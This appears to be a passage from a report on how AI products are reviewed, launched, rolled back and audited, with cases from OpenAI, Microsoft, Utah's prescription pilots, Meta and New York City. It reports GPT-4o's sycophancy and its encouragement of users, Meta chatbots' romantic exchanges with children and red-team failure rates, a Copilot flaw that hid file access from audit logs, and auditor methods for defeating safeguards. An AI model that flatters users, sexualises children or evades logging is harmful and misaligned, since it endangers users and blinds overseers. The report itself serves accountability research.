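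OpenAI has kept at least part of this promise. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report that OpenAI published in August 2025, includes a sycophancy test on which the main model scored 0.052 and the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). Two months later, OpenAI decided to test new models for emotional reliance, which also fits the promise.

The promise to block launches is much harder to check. The public usually sees nothing when a company holds back a model, so outsiders cannot tell a company that blocks bad updates from one that never blocks any. OpenAI wrote and ran the GPT-5 sycophancy test itself and did not publish a score that would have stopped the release. In July 2025 four former US government technologists, writing for Georgetown Law, found that OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.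 They also asked who had authorised the April update and what result the company had required, neither of which OpenAI disclosed in its long account.

OpenAI could make the promise easier to check by publishing the blocking score for each behaviour before it tests a model, and the result afterwards. It could also publish a yearly count of the updates it delayed or abandoned for such reasons. These steps would show whether the company followed its own rules, though not whether its tests were good.

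### How Microsoft released Copilot Health

Microsoft users ask more than 50 million health questions a day across products such as Bing and Copilot. The Copilot Health team began with the two risks described earlier, unreliable sources and missing information about the user.

The team chose safeguards for each risk. To improve the sources, it used the US National Academy of Medicine's published criteria for judging credibility and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To fill in missing information, the assistant asks follow-up questions if the user agrees. Testers also attacked the product to look for unusual failures before its release to selected US adults in May 2026.

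It makes sense to name the risks first so the team knows what to test for. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that something was wrong with the model, whereas a clinician reviewing Copilot Health could check whether it had failed to ask a necessary question. Microsoft also had an easier choice because nobody was using the product yet, so a small release took nothing away from anyone.

Microsoft reports that more than 250 clinicians took part, but not what they concluded. They might have judged 85% of the answers safe, or 99.9%. Microsoft also does not say what result would have delayed the launch, how often the assistant still fails to ask a necessary question, how many people received access, or what evidence would justify expanding access. The company may well have settled all of this internally. Its decision may have been a good one, but the public knows less about how it was made than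 about how OpenAI made its bad decision.

### What each stage of a release can show

A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. OpenAI took its update from a small test to all of ChatGPT in about a day. If it had first stopped at 1% of users, about five million people a week would have had the new model, enough to produce complaints about flattery.

Small stages are much worse at revealing rare harm, for the same reason as A/B tests. Under the earlier assumptions about the summariser, one week at each stage would look like this:

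| Stage | Summaries | Serious errors | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 volunteers | 700,000 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 500,000 users | 35 million | 350 | 7 |
| All 50 million users | 3.5 billion | 35,000 | 700 |

There is an 87% chance that nobody comes to harm in the first week, so a week without complaints is almost no evidence that the summariser is safe. But if the volunteers agree to share their messages, an automated grader with the 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity assumed earlier would probably flag five or six of the seven serious errors. It would also flag about 7,000 good summaries, which people could read in roughly 117 hours. The first stage is useful mainly because the company can inspect almost every summary, which it could not do with 3.5 billion.

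### Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions

A staged release needs a rule for moving to the next stage, and Utah has published one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began using this scheme to let an AI issue initial prescriptions for acne, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

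The AI looks at pictures of the patient's face and structured medical information, and can choose only from an approved list of creams and other treatments for the skin. It has to refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Nolla calls itself a way to reach people who would otherwise wait a long time or go without care.

Oversight loosens in three stages, but the details differ between ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which also apply to a physical therapy pilot.

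| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it, for 100 patients | Two independent doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI issues prescriptions to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards | Doctors review the prescriptions weekly afterwards |
| 3 | A doctor reviews a weekly sample | Doctors review at least 10% every month |

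Nolla is bound by the version in the safety protocol attached to its contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). A pilot can leave the first stage only after showing that doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI has not missed any case in which it should have stopped.

By the rule of three, a clean record would show the following about serious errors:

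| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Chance of seeing an error that happens once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6%, or about 1 in 170 | 39% |

The first 100 patients can therefore reveal a fault that affects one person in 20, but probably not one that affects one in 1,000. Even after 500 patients, the reviewers would more likely than not have missed the rarer fault. These figures also assume that doctors recognise every error when they review a case, but a reaction that appears three weeks later would not be in the file.

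Only applicants who should be refused can test whether the AI refuses them, so even a large group provides little evidence about missed stops if it includes few such people. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, 500 applicants include about ten pregnant people. The AI could correctly refuse all ten and still fail to refuse as many as a quarter of pregnant applicants in wider use. Testers can largely solve this by submitting a few hundred invented applications that should be refused. Utah says independent auditors will test the system's limits, which could include doing this.

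The 95% agreement rule has a similar problem. If doctors agree with the AI in 96 of the first 100 cases, the true rate could be between about 90% and 99%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases, but that figure doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were. Two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams for the same face, so a fair comparison would also include how often doctors agree with each other. Utah could measure this by having two doctors independently review each early case.

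For acne creams, this amount of evidence may be enough. A wrong choice usually means irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment, and the patient can stop using the cream. Utah says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. An error rate of 1 in 170 would be unacceptable for a drug that controls heart rhythm.

Utah has already had to tighten a rule of this kind. Its first prescription pilot, run by Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions that a doctor has written. Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed this to 250 in each group of medicines. Without the change, the company could have reached 250 with common blood pressure pills and moved on with almost no evidence about its riskier medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the pilot's list, including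 flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

In April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal. This is a good argument as long as the doctors check the AI's work carefully, but approving renewals without checking becomes more tempting as the AI's record improves.

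The decision to launch a feature depends on whether it helps people as well as whether it is safe. About three months after the Doctronic pilot began, Utah had received no reports of serious incidents, but it also had no robust evidence that the service helped anyone, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state planned to measure most benefits in later stages. Checking safety first protects patients, but until those results arrive, nobody has shown that the product is fit for its purpose.

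Companies usually disclaim liability for physical or medical harm that their AI's output causes, but Nolla's contract bars it from doing so in its terms of use. The state can relax only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app might count as a medical device and, if so, could need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Monitoring and rollback

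The people who approve a launch should also decide beforehand what would make them reverse it, because a team that has worked on a feature for a year will find reasons to wait for more data after the launch. Under Utah's rules, Nolla must report a severe injury, a data breach or a critical failure to the state within 24 hours. The AI then immediately stops operating independently, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription.

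The summariser's team could set triggers such as these:

- One confirmed case in which someone took the wrong dose because of a summary: switch off summaries of medical messages the same day.
- More than one reversed instruction in a weekly sample of 10,000 summaries that mention medicine: return to the previous version.
- Twice the usual rate of complaints in any one language: stop summaries in that language until someone has looked into it.

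The second trigger suits the limit of 1 in 10,000 medical summaries calculated earlier. A summariser exactly at the limit would set off a false alarm in about 26% of weeks. If the error rate rose to five times the limit, the trigger would go off in 96% of weeks. A more sensitive trigger would catch smaller increases but interrupt a good product more often.

Complaints alone are a poor way to monitor a feature, because many users never notice an error. Checking a sample of outputs helps. Running the fixed test set on the live product every night also helps, because a change elsewhere in the app may cause a fault. In Utah's third stage, reviewers check 10% of prescriptions, so they have only a 10% chance of seeing an error that happens once in a month. The state therefore also requires a review of every reported injury or disagreement.

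Monitoring can fail too. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the log that Microsoft's business customers rely on. Microsoft could check whether anyone had exploited the flaw only because a separate system had also recorded the activity. It searched more than 90 million entries, found no evidence of exploitation, and fixed the log.

A company should practise a rollback before it needs one. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old model safely, and the change to the model's instructions gave users some protection in the meantime. OpenAI made that change late on a Sunday night, so somebody with the authority to act was evidently available. A company can reasonably require less approval to withdraw a feature than to launch it, because a mistaken withdrawal usually inconveniences users for only a few days.

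Restoring the old version does not undo what the new one did. A user who stopped taking medication on Saturday with ChatGPT's encouragement would not learn on Tuesday that the model had been faulty unless OpenAI told them. Georgetown Law asked how the company had informed the people who received such answers. A rollback plan should therefore specify whom the company will contact and how it will find them. For an agent that sends emails or deletes files, it should also list the actions the company can reverse.

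### When an update needs a new review

OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Afterwards it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this would mean a full review of every change, which no large company could manage. It is more practical to decide in advance how much review each kind of change needs:

| Change to the summariser | Minimum review |
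|---|---|
| New colour for a button | Ordinary software checks |
| New instructions to the model | Fixed test set, plus hands-on testing |
| New model, or a new version of the old one | Every test that supports a release criterion, then a staged release |
| New group of users, new language, or the ability to send replies | Updated impact assessment, new tests and a new decision |

The team should test the finished update as a whole, because changes that look good individually can do damage when combined, as OpenAI's did. An update with ten changes contains 45 pairs, and testing each pair would take far longer than testing the final product properly.

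A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when the model changes. The toymaker that used GPT-4o in its teddy bear, for example, depended on OpenAI's decisions about that model. Such a company should ask its supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement. It should also run its own tests before it switches, because the supplier's tests can show that the new model is better on average but will not cover situations specific to the product, such as a four-year-old asking a teddy bear about matches.

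Teams usually compare an update with the version just before it, which can hide a slow decline. Suppose a company accepts any update that makes at most 5% more errors than the previous version. After ten such updates, the feature could make 63% more errors than the version the company originally approved. The team should keep the original results and compare every update with those as well.

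## What internal reviews catch and why they miss harms

Outsiders rarely have a company's old models or original test results, so only its own staff can compare an update with every earlier version. Staff also see a feature while it is still a plan. At that stage, the summariser's team could change a line in the design document so that messages about medicine are shown word for word. After launch, the same change takes new code and new tests, and the errors continue until the fix is ready.

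*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal audits because outside auditors could usually only send inputs to a finished product and study the outputs. Companies protected training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Outside auditors also tended to arrive after the product had hurt people. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, so they knew first-hand what access insiders have, but their employer also benefits from auditing itself.

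Some harms are visible only in a company's own data. In June 2019, Meta staff examined inappropriate contact with children on Instagram and found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Outsiders could have set up test accounts, but they could not have counted recommendations to real offenders. The figure appears in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in a child safety lawsuit that the state brought against Meta. Seven years after staff identified the harm, the court found that Meta's software still recommended vulnerable children's accounts to predators when it predicted that the predators would engage with them.

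### The 2020 internal audit procedure

Raji and colleagues propose a five-stage audit that a dedicated team of employees carries out before launch. The auditors check the product against the company's declared principles, such as safety, privacy and non-discrimination. The paper illustrates the audit with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

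1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for, which principles apply and how similar products have gone wrong. They write an ethical review and an assessment of the social effects, but hardly touch the system itself. The booth looks harmless at this stage. A mistake by the screening tool could cost a child's life or separate a family.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who built and decided what, and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists how each part could fail and what would follow. The booth could fail people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, or whose culture expects a serious face in photographs.
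3. **Collecting documents.** They check that the records are complete, including descriptions of the model's performance and of its training data. If something is missing, they can make the product team write it. About 78% of the people in the booth's training photographs are 45 or younger, a reason to test it on older faces.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity. The booth turns out to work less well for some groups, which conflicts with the principle of non-discrimination.
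5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The booth's developers might retrain the model on more varied photographs and leave the smile trigger off until a customer chooses it. The company might delay or cancel the screening tool. The auditors file all the documents together and write a summary report.

The interviews are the most distinctive part because they can uncover decisions that are reasonable separately but harmful in combination. The summariser's outdated dose could arise this way if one team built message editing and another built summary storage. A form completed by only one of the teams would probably not reveal the problem.

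Both products are invented, so the paper shows how an audit would proceed but not that it prevents harm. Raji and colleagues do not say how to choose which products to audit or how good a test result must be. They acknowledge that auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can become a way to protect the company's reputation. Relying on the company's principles is another weakness, because an auditor can find violations of them but may pass a product that follows bad ones.

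### What 161 studies of company practice found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies, dated from 2019 to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them annotated the studies, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes.

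Practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. In many studies from before 2023, developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies usually knew about these issues. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said AI ethics was generally being taken more seriously. Companies have created jobs dedicated to it, and fairness tests that individuals once improvised have become routine in some teams. Many practitioners now use software toolkits that earlier participants had often never heard of.

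Practitioners often lack the training, support and practical tools they need. More than 120 of the studies report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and more than 120 that companies give the work too little priority. Over 100 describe guidance or tools as too general for daily use. In one study, participants tried to remove sex bias from a model by deleting the data on people's sex. A toolkit can't help much if its users don't know that this often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a person's job history.

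The evidence on what practitioners experience is stronger than the evidence on what works. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, while only two studies included controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues therefore cannot establish whether a new job title or toolkit reduces harm. They count the papers that mention a problem, so their figures don't measure how many companies have it. Most of the research predates the widespread use of generative AI or does not focus on it, and only nine papers included participants from Asia.

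Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review. Their conclusions are unflattering to technology companies, so there is no obvious sign that the five protected their employer. But specialists in responsible AI have a professional reason to conclude that companies should invest more in it.

### Launch deadlines and incentives

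Practitioners often have to fit their checks into a schedule the product team has already set. According to Deng and colleagues, participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) blamed unreasonable deadlines for superficial tests of bias. Other studies describe managers who resisted such work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

Suppose the summariser's team realises a week before launch that it needs 30,000 medical messages for testing, which would take six weeks to collect. Everyone would see the delay, but the first injury from skipping the tests might occur after the manager has moved to another job. An honest manager can therefore conclude from experience that skipping tests usually works.

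Giving reviews low priority also drives away the people who could do them better. Some practitioners told researchers that colleagues had moved to projects with more staff and money. Those who remained often took on work outside their own jobs, and many studies link this to burnout. The shortage is usually worse at start-ups, which may be trying to survive until their next funding round.

### Reviewers without the power to stop a launch

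A reviewer can find a serious problem in time and still fail to persuade others to act on it. Some researchers have proposed AI review boards modelled on the committees that approve medical research. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

Messages from Meta suggest how safety staff can lose such an argument. In early 2024, the company released AI companions, chatbots designed for personal relationships with users. That January, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that portrayed people under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed. In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for a control that would let parents switch the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group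 had refused because Mark Zuckerberg had decided against it.

New Mexico's attorney general included these messages in a court filing. Reuters reported on the filing in January 2026, in a story that LexisNexis carried as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The documents cited in the filing include nothing Zuckerberg wrote. In one message, an employee reported that Zuckerberg did want to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that portrayed minors.

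If the messages are accurate, the safety staff won one argument but lost the one over parental controls. They had already identified the risk, so a longer impact assessment would probably not have changed that outcome. A company's leaders must be able to overrule reviewers, who can be wrong or too cautious. But an employee's second-hand report of a "Mark decision" is a poor record of why a company rejected a protection for children.

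### Narrow instructions

Reviewers mostly find what their employer asks them to look for. Deng and colleagues cite research by Metcalf and colleagues (2019) in which companies told practitioners to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than search for harmful bias. A reviewer with those instructions would investigate an error likely to reach the newspapers. They could miss the summariser regularly misreading one dialect, because users might stop using it without any journalist hearing about the problem.

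Skilled testers can also miss harms when their brief is too narrow. OpenAI had not asked its testers to look for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so they reported only a vague feeling that something was off. Review tools can be too narrow as well. Many fairness toolkits check a model's predictions but do not help a team examine how it defined the problem or chose the data. Practitioners who work on chatbots told researchers that standard toolkits were a poor fit for problems such as emotional manipulation.

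Specialists may also have different concerns from the people who use their products. In a survey by Jakesch and colleagues (2022), AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while members of the public were more likely to put safety and privacy first. Neither group is necessarily right, but a company that consults only its specialists will get a list of concerns shaped by their priorities.

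### Forms filled in for compliance

Many practitioners in the reviewed studies feared that their checks were becoming a box-ticking exercise. One team filled in forms after finishing its work, to satisfy clients. Balayn and colleagues (2023) saw people run every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then pick some to argue that the model was fair.

A team that chooses its fairness measures after seeing the results can easily make an unfair model look good. If the model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the team should still choose its measures in advance.

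Compliance work can spread because it protects the company, even when it does not protect users. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by creating new procedures. Courts accepted these as evidence of diligence, sometimes even when the employers' practices had not changed. The reviewers think something similar may already be happening with AI.

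Raji and colleagues borrow a partial remedy from aviation, where good checklists avoid yes-or-no questions. A team can easily tick off "Have you considered children?", but would find it difficult to answer "Which messages about children did you test, and what went wrong?" without having run the tests.

### Fear of creating evidence

An honest review can later help someone sue the company. Suppose a reviewer writes that the summariser will probably reverse the meaning of 50 medicine instructions a day. If a child takes the wrong dose, the family's lawyer may be able to obtain the review. So a cautious manager might ask the reviewer to write "low risk", or to discuss the problem by phone instead.

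The New Mexico case makes this fear understandable. The court relied heavily on Meta's own research when it found that the company had knowingly designed its platforms in ways that harmed teenagers. Witnesses discussed a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". In an August 2022 presentation, staff estimated that 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed behaviour associated with problematic use over a week.

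But the jury's $375 million penalty against Meta, for 75,000 violations of consumer protection law, concerned what the company had told the public about its platforms and what it had left out, not the research. A company that studied a risk, reduced it and warned users would have a much better defence. European regulators can also fine a company for failing to write an assessment.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so companies can keep some documents out of court. During a separate trial in August 2026, lawyers for several states asked a federal judge to make Meta re-examine all its privilege claims, according to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*. The judge later raised her own concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social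 Media Harms*.

These disputes do not show that anyone at Meta avoided a safety review or softened its conclusions, so the evidence for this cause is weaker than for deadlines or lack of authority. But if lawyers restrict who can read a risk assessment, the engineer who could fix the problem may never see it.

### Harms that company policy allows

The most troubling failures occur when reviewers follow rules that permit the harm. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. Reuters obtained the document in August 2025, and its report appears in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

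The standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In one approved example, a chatbot could lavish praise on the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though the standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a false story about a living person's health if it added that the story was untrue.

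According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. A well-designed review would involve these kinds of people. A tester who marked conversations against the standards would have passed a romantic exchange with a child, so running more tests would not have exposed the problem.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the new version.

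The approvers may have missed a few terrible examples in a very long document, or they may have approved them knowingly. The standards distinguished between acceptable and unacceptable ways to describe a child's body, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. Either explanation reflects badly on the review. If Stone was right that Meta's other policies already prohibited this material, an auditor who compared the two sets of rules could have found the conflict before a journalist did.

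The standards may also reflect habits from moderating social media, where a company decides which of its users' posts to allow. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it. A rule that protects people's freedom to say offensive things makes much less sense when applied to what a company's own product generates for a child.

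### What later court evidence has established

After the report, Meta changed its chatbots so they would not discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until a new version was ready.

The New Mexico trial then revealed results from Meta's own red teaming. A company report dated 6 June 2025 recorded failure rates of 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for a category that included sex crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm, according to Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. Damon McCoy, an expert witness, testified that Meta's chatbots broke the company's own content rules almost two-thirds of the time. Meta said publicly that these results were why it had not launched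 the product. If so, this internal review worked. Either way, red-team scores are weak evidence of how the chatbots would behave in ordinary use.

In its August 2026 judgment, the court found that harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised use of its chatbots. It cited an expert's testimony about how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots and the dangers to users under 18. That finding does not rest on the content standards or establish who was responsible for approving them. Chatbots were a small part of the case, which was mainly about social media. The New Mexico Department of Justice's summary, *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), does not mention them. It puts the total cost to Meta at $942 million.

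Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, KSL NewsRadio reported. Meta must also prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate a sexualised interaction with a child. The order protects only children in that state, and it is unclear how well its safety measures will work, according to Education Week (2026).

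Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over its social media platforms. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The settlement ended the federal trial before the jury decided whether the states were right.

### What better procedure can fix

One test is whether a harm would still get through if every employee followed the procedure perfectly. By this test, narrow instructions and careless forms are largely problems of procedure. A company can ask reviewers to report any serious harm they notice, even if it is outside their assignment. It can also require written reasons, check a random sample of forms against the finished products, and return any that do not match.

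A company can reduce deadline pressure by reserving six weeks for testing before it announces a launch date, and by judging managers on the effects of their features in the two years after release. It will still be under pressure when a competitor launches first. It can also let reviewers pause a launch until a named executive overrules them in writing. This would have left a clear record of who rejected parental controls at Meta and why, but the executive would still work for the company that wanted to launch.

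Better procedure can do even less about the fear of creating evidence, because more thorough records give anyone who later sues the company more to use. Clear rules on privilege can keep lawyers from restricting routine safety findings, but only courts and legislators can change how much those findings hurt the company in a lawsuit.

When a company decides how much harm is acceptable, it is judging a product it expects to profit from. Consulting parents, child psychologists and critics before writing the standards would probably have caught the worst of Meta's examples, but a company can ignore their advice. Raji and colleagues point out that internal audits have helped control risk in aviation, food and medicines, but those industries also require other checks.

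## What external audit adds and where it falls short

Most chat assistants and message summarisers can launch without a public body's approval, unlike new airliners, whose designs a regulator must approve before they carry passengers. Outside scrutiny of consumer AI therefore comes from several groups with very different powers. People call much of this work auditing, whether hired testers attack the product for two weeks or someone checks the company's paperwork. Even where the law requires an audit, the meaning of the term "often remains vague", according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024).

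### Four kinds of outside check

| | Who pays | Who sets the criteria | What access testers get | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired red team | The company | The company, often with the testers | Often an unreleased version, sometimes with its filters off | The company, which may publish a summary |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | International standards bodies | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The company sees the findings, and the public usually sees only the certificate |
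| Audit required by law | Usually the company | Legislators and regulators, though auditors fill the gaps | Depends on the law | Usually the public, sometimes in edited form |
| Uninvited testing | Donors, research funders or the testers themselves | The testers | Usually what any customer gets | Anyone, if the testers publish |

In an external audit, strictly speaking, an independent body assesses a system against stated criteria and reports its own conclusion. A hired red team rarely does this. Suppose a company pays specialists to spend two weeks attacking its summariser, and they find three ways to make a scam look like a message from the user's bank. Fixing all three makes users safer, but nobody outside the company learns what the testers tried or what they failed to find.

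ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation has to assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. A certification body reads the records and interviews staff, then normally returns every year during the three-year certificate. An auditor doing this at Snap might have noticed how late the company assessed My AI.

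The standard sets no maximum error rate for any product. A company could follow an orderly process and still approve a summariser that its staff had tested on only 50 easy chats. The certificate is therefore evidence of how a company works, and only indirect evidence of the quality of its products.

Uninvited testers have found several of the faults described earlier, including speech-to-text software that made more errors for Black speakers and toys that told children how to light matches. They don't need a company's permission to investigate questions it might find awkward, but they usually have to work without its help.

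### What access lets an auditor conclude

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main levels of access. Applied to the summariser, they would allow findings such as these:

| Access | What the auditor can use | A possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | A particular chat produces a summary with the wrong dose |
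| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | The model was almost as likely to write the right dose |
| White-box | The whole model, including its learned numbers and the ability to retrain it | Certain unusual wordings reliably make the model drop the word "not" |
| Outside-the-box | Design documents, code, training data and the company's own test results | The app does not refresh a summary after the sender edits a message |

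An auditor with black-box access can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none, because nobody can try every input. The auditor also cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. If the company knows the test questions in advance, it can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then have a program use those calculations to search for inputs that cause a failure. This can produce nonsensical-looking strings that defeat a safeguard and that no human tester would think to type. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. If the model quickly starts giving dangerous instructions, its safety training had hidden that ability without removing it.

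White-box access can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only converse with the chatbot can only collect examples and look for flattery. An auditor who can see the model's internal activity can train a simple program to predict from it whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program can't, the model probably doesn't retain the information needed to flatter the user this way. The methods are imperfect, and a better program might succeed.

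Casper and colleagues focus mostly on models. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models and so benefits from wider access. For a consumer feature, the documents may matter more than the model's internal numbers. The summariser's outdated dose comes from the way the app stores summaries, so an auditor might find the problem quickly by reading the design document but could miss it even after a long study of the model.

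*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is a necessary minimum because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system, works with any underlying technology, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is a good argument against relying on documents alone, since a design document may describe a refresh that the finished app never performs. An auditor still needs the documents to know what to check in the live product.

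Companies worry that auditors will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the company under a confidentiality agreement. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. The researchers also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, which would take almost no effort. A finding of no serious problems means much less from an auditor who spent a week typing questions than from one who also read the complaints file.

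### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, the most thoroughly studied AI audit law, shows what can happen when a law requires an audit but leaves most of the details to companies. It covers hiring software rather than consumer features. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor and posts a summary of the audit online.

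New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 to keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

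For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties if one gives more weight to a recruiter's opinion. Outsiders therefore cannot distinguish an employer that has no tool covered by the law from one that ignores the law, which the researchers call "null compliance".

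An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason not to publish it. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more. That may be one reason 96% of the ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered the 116 audits they could find, 53% of which contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. The earlier sample had 386 ratios in 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If 4% of ratios were below 0.8 and were spread randomly across reports, about 70% of reports that size would contain at least one.

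Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9, but the auditor leaves out 40 applicants of unknown sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced only 45 of 140 women, and the ratio falls to 0.64. If it advanced all 40, the ratio rises to 1.21. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

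Some audits barely tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data if there is too little real data, and at least one audit used a computer's random number function to generate the applicants' scores. Random scores favour no group, so an audit that uses them will usually find little bias whatever the real tool does. Employers can also rely on results pooled from other companies, even if the pool includes little or no data from their own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that awarded passes even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and no published audit in which that auditor gave a fail.

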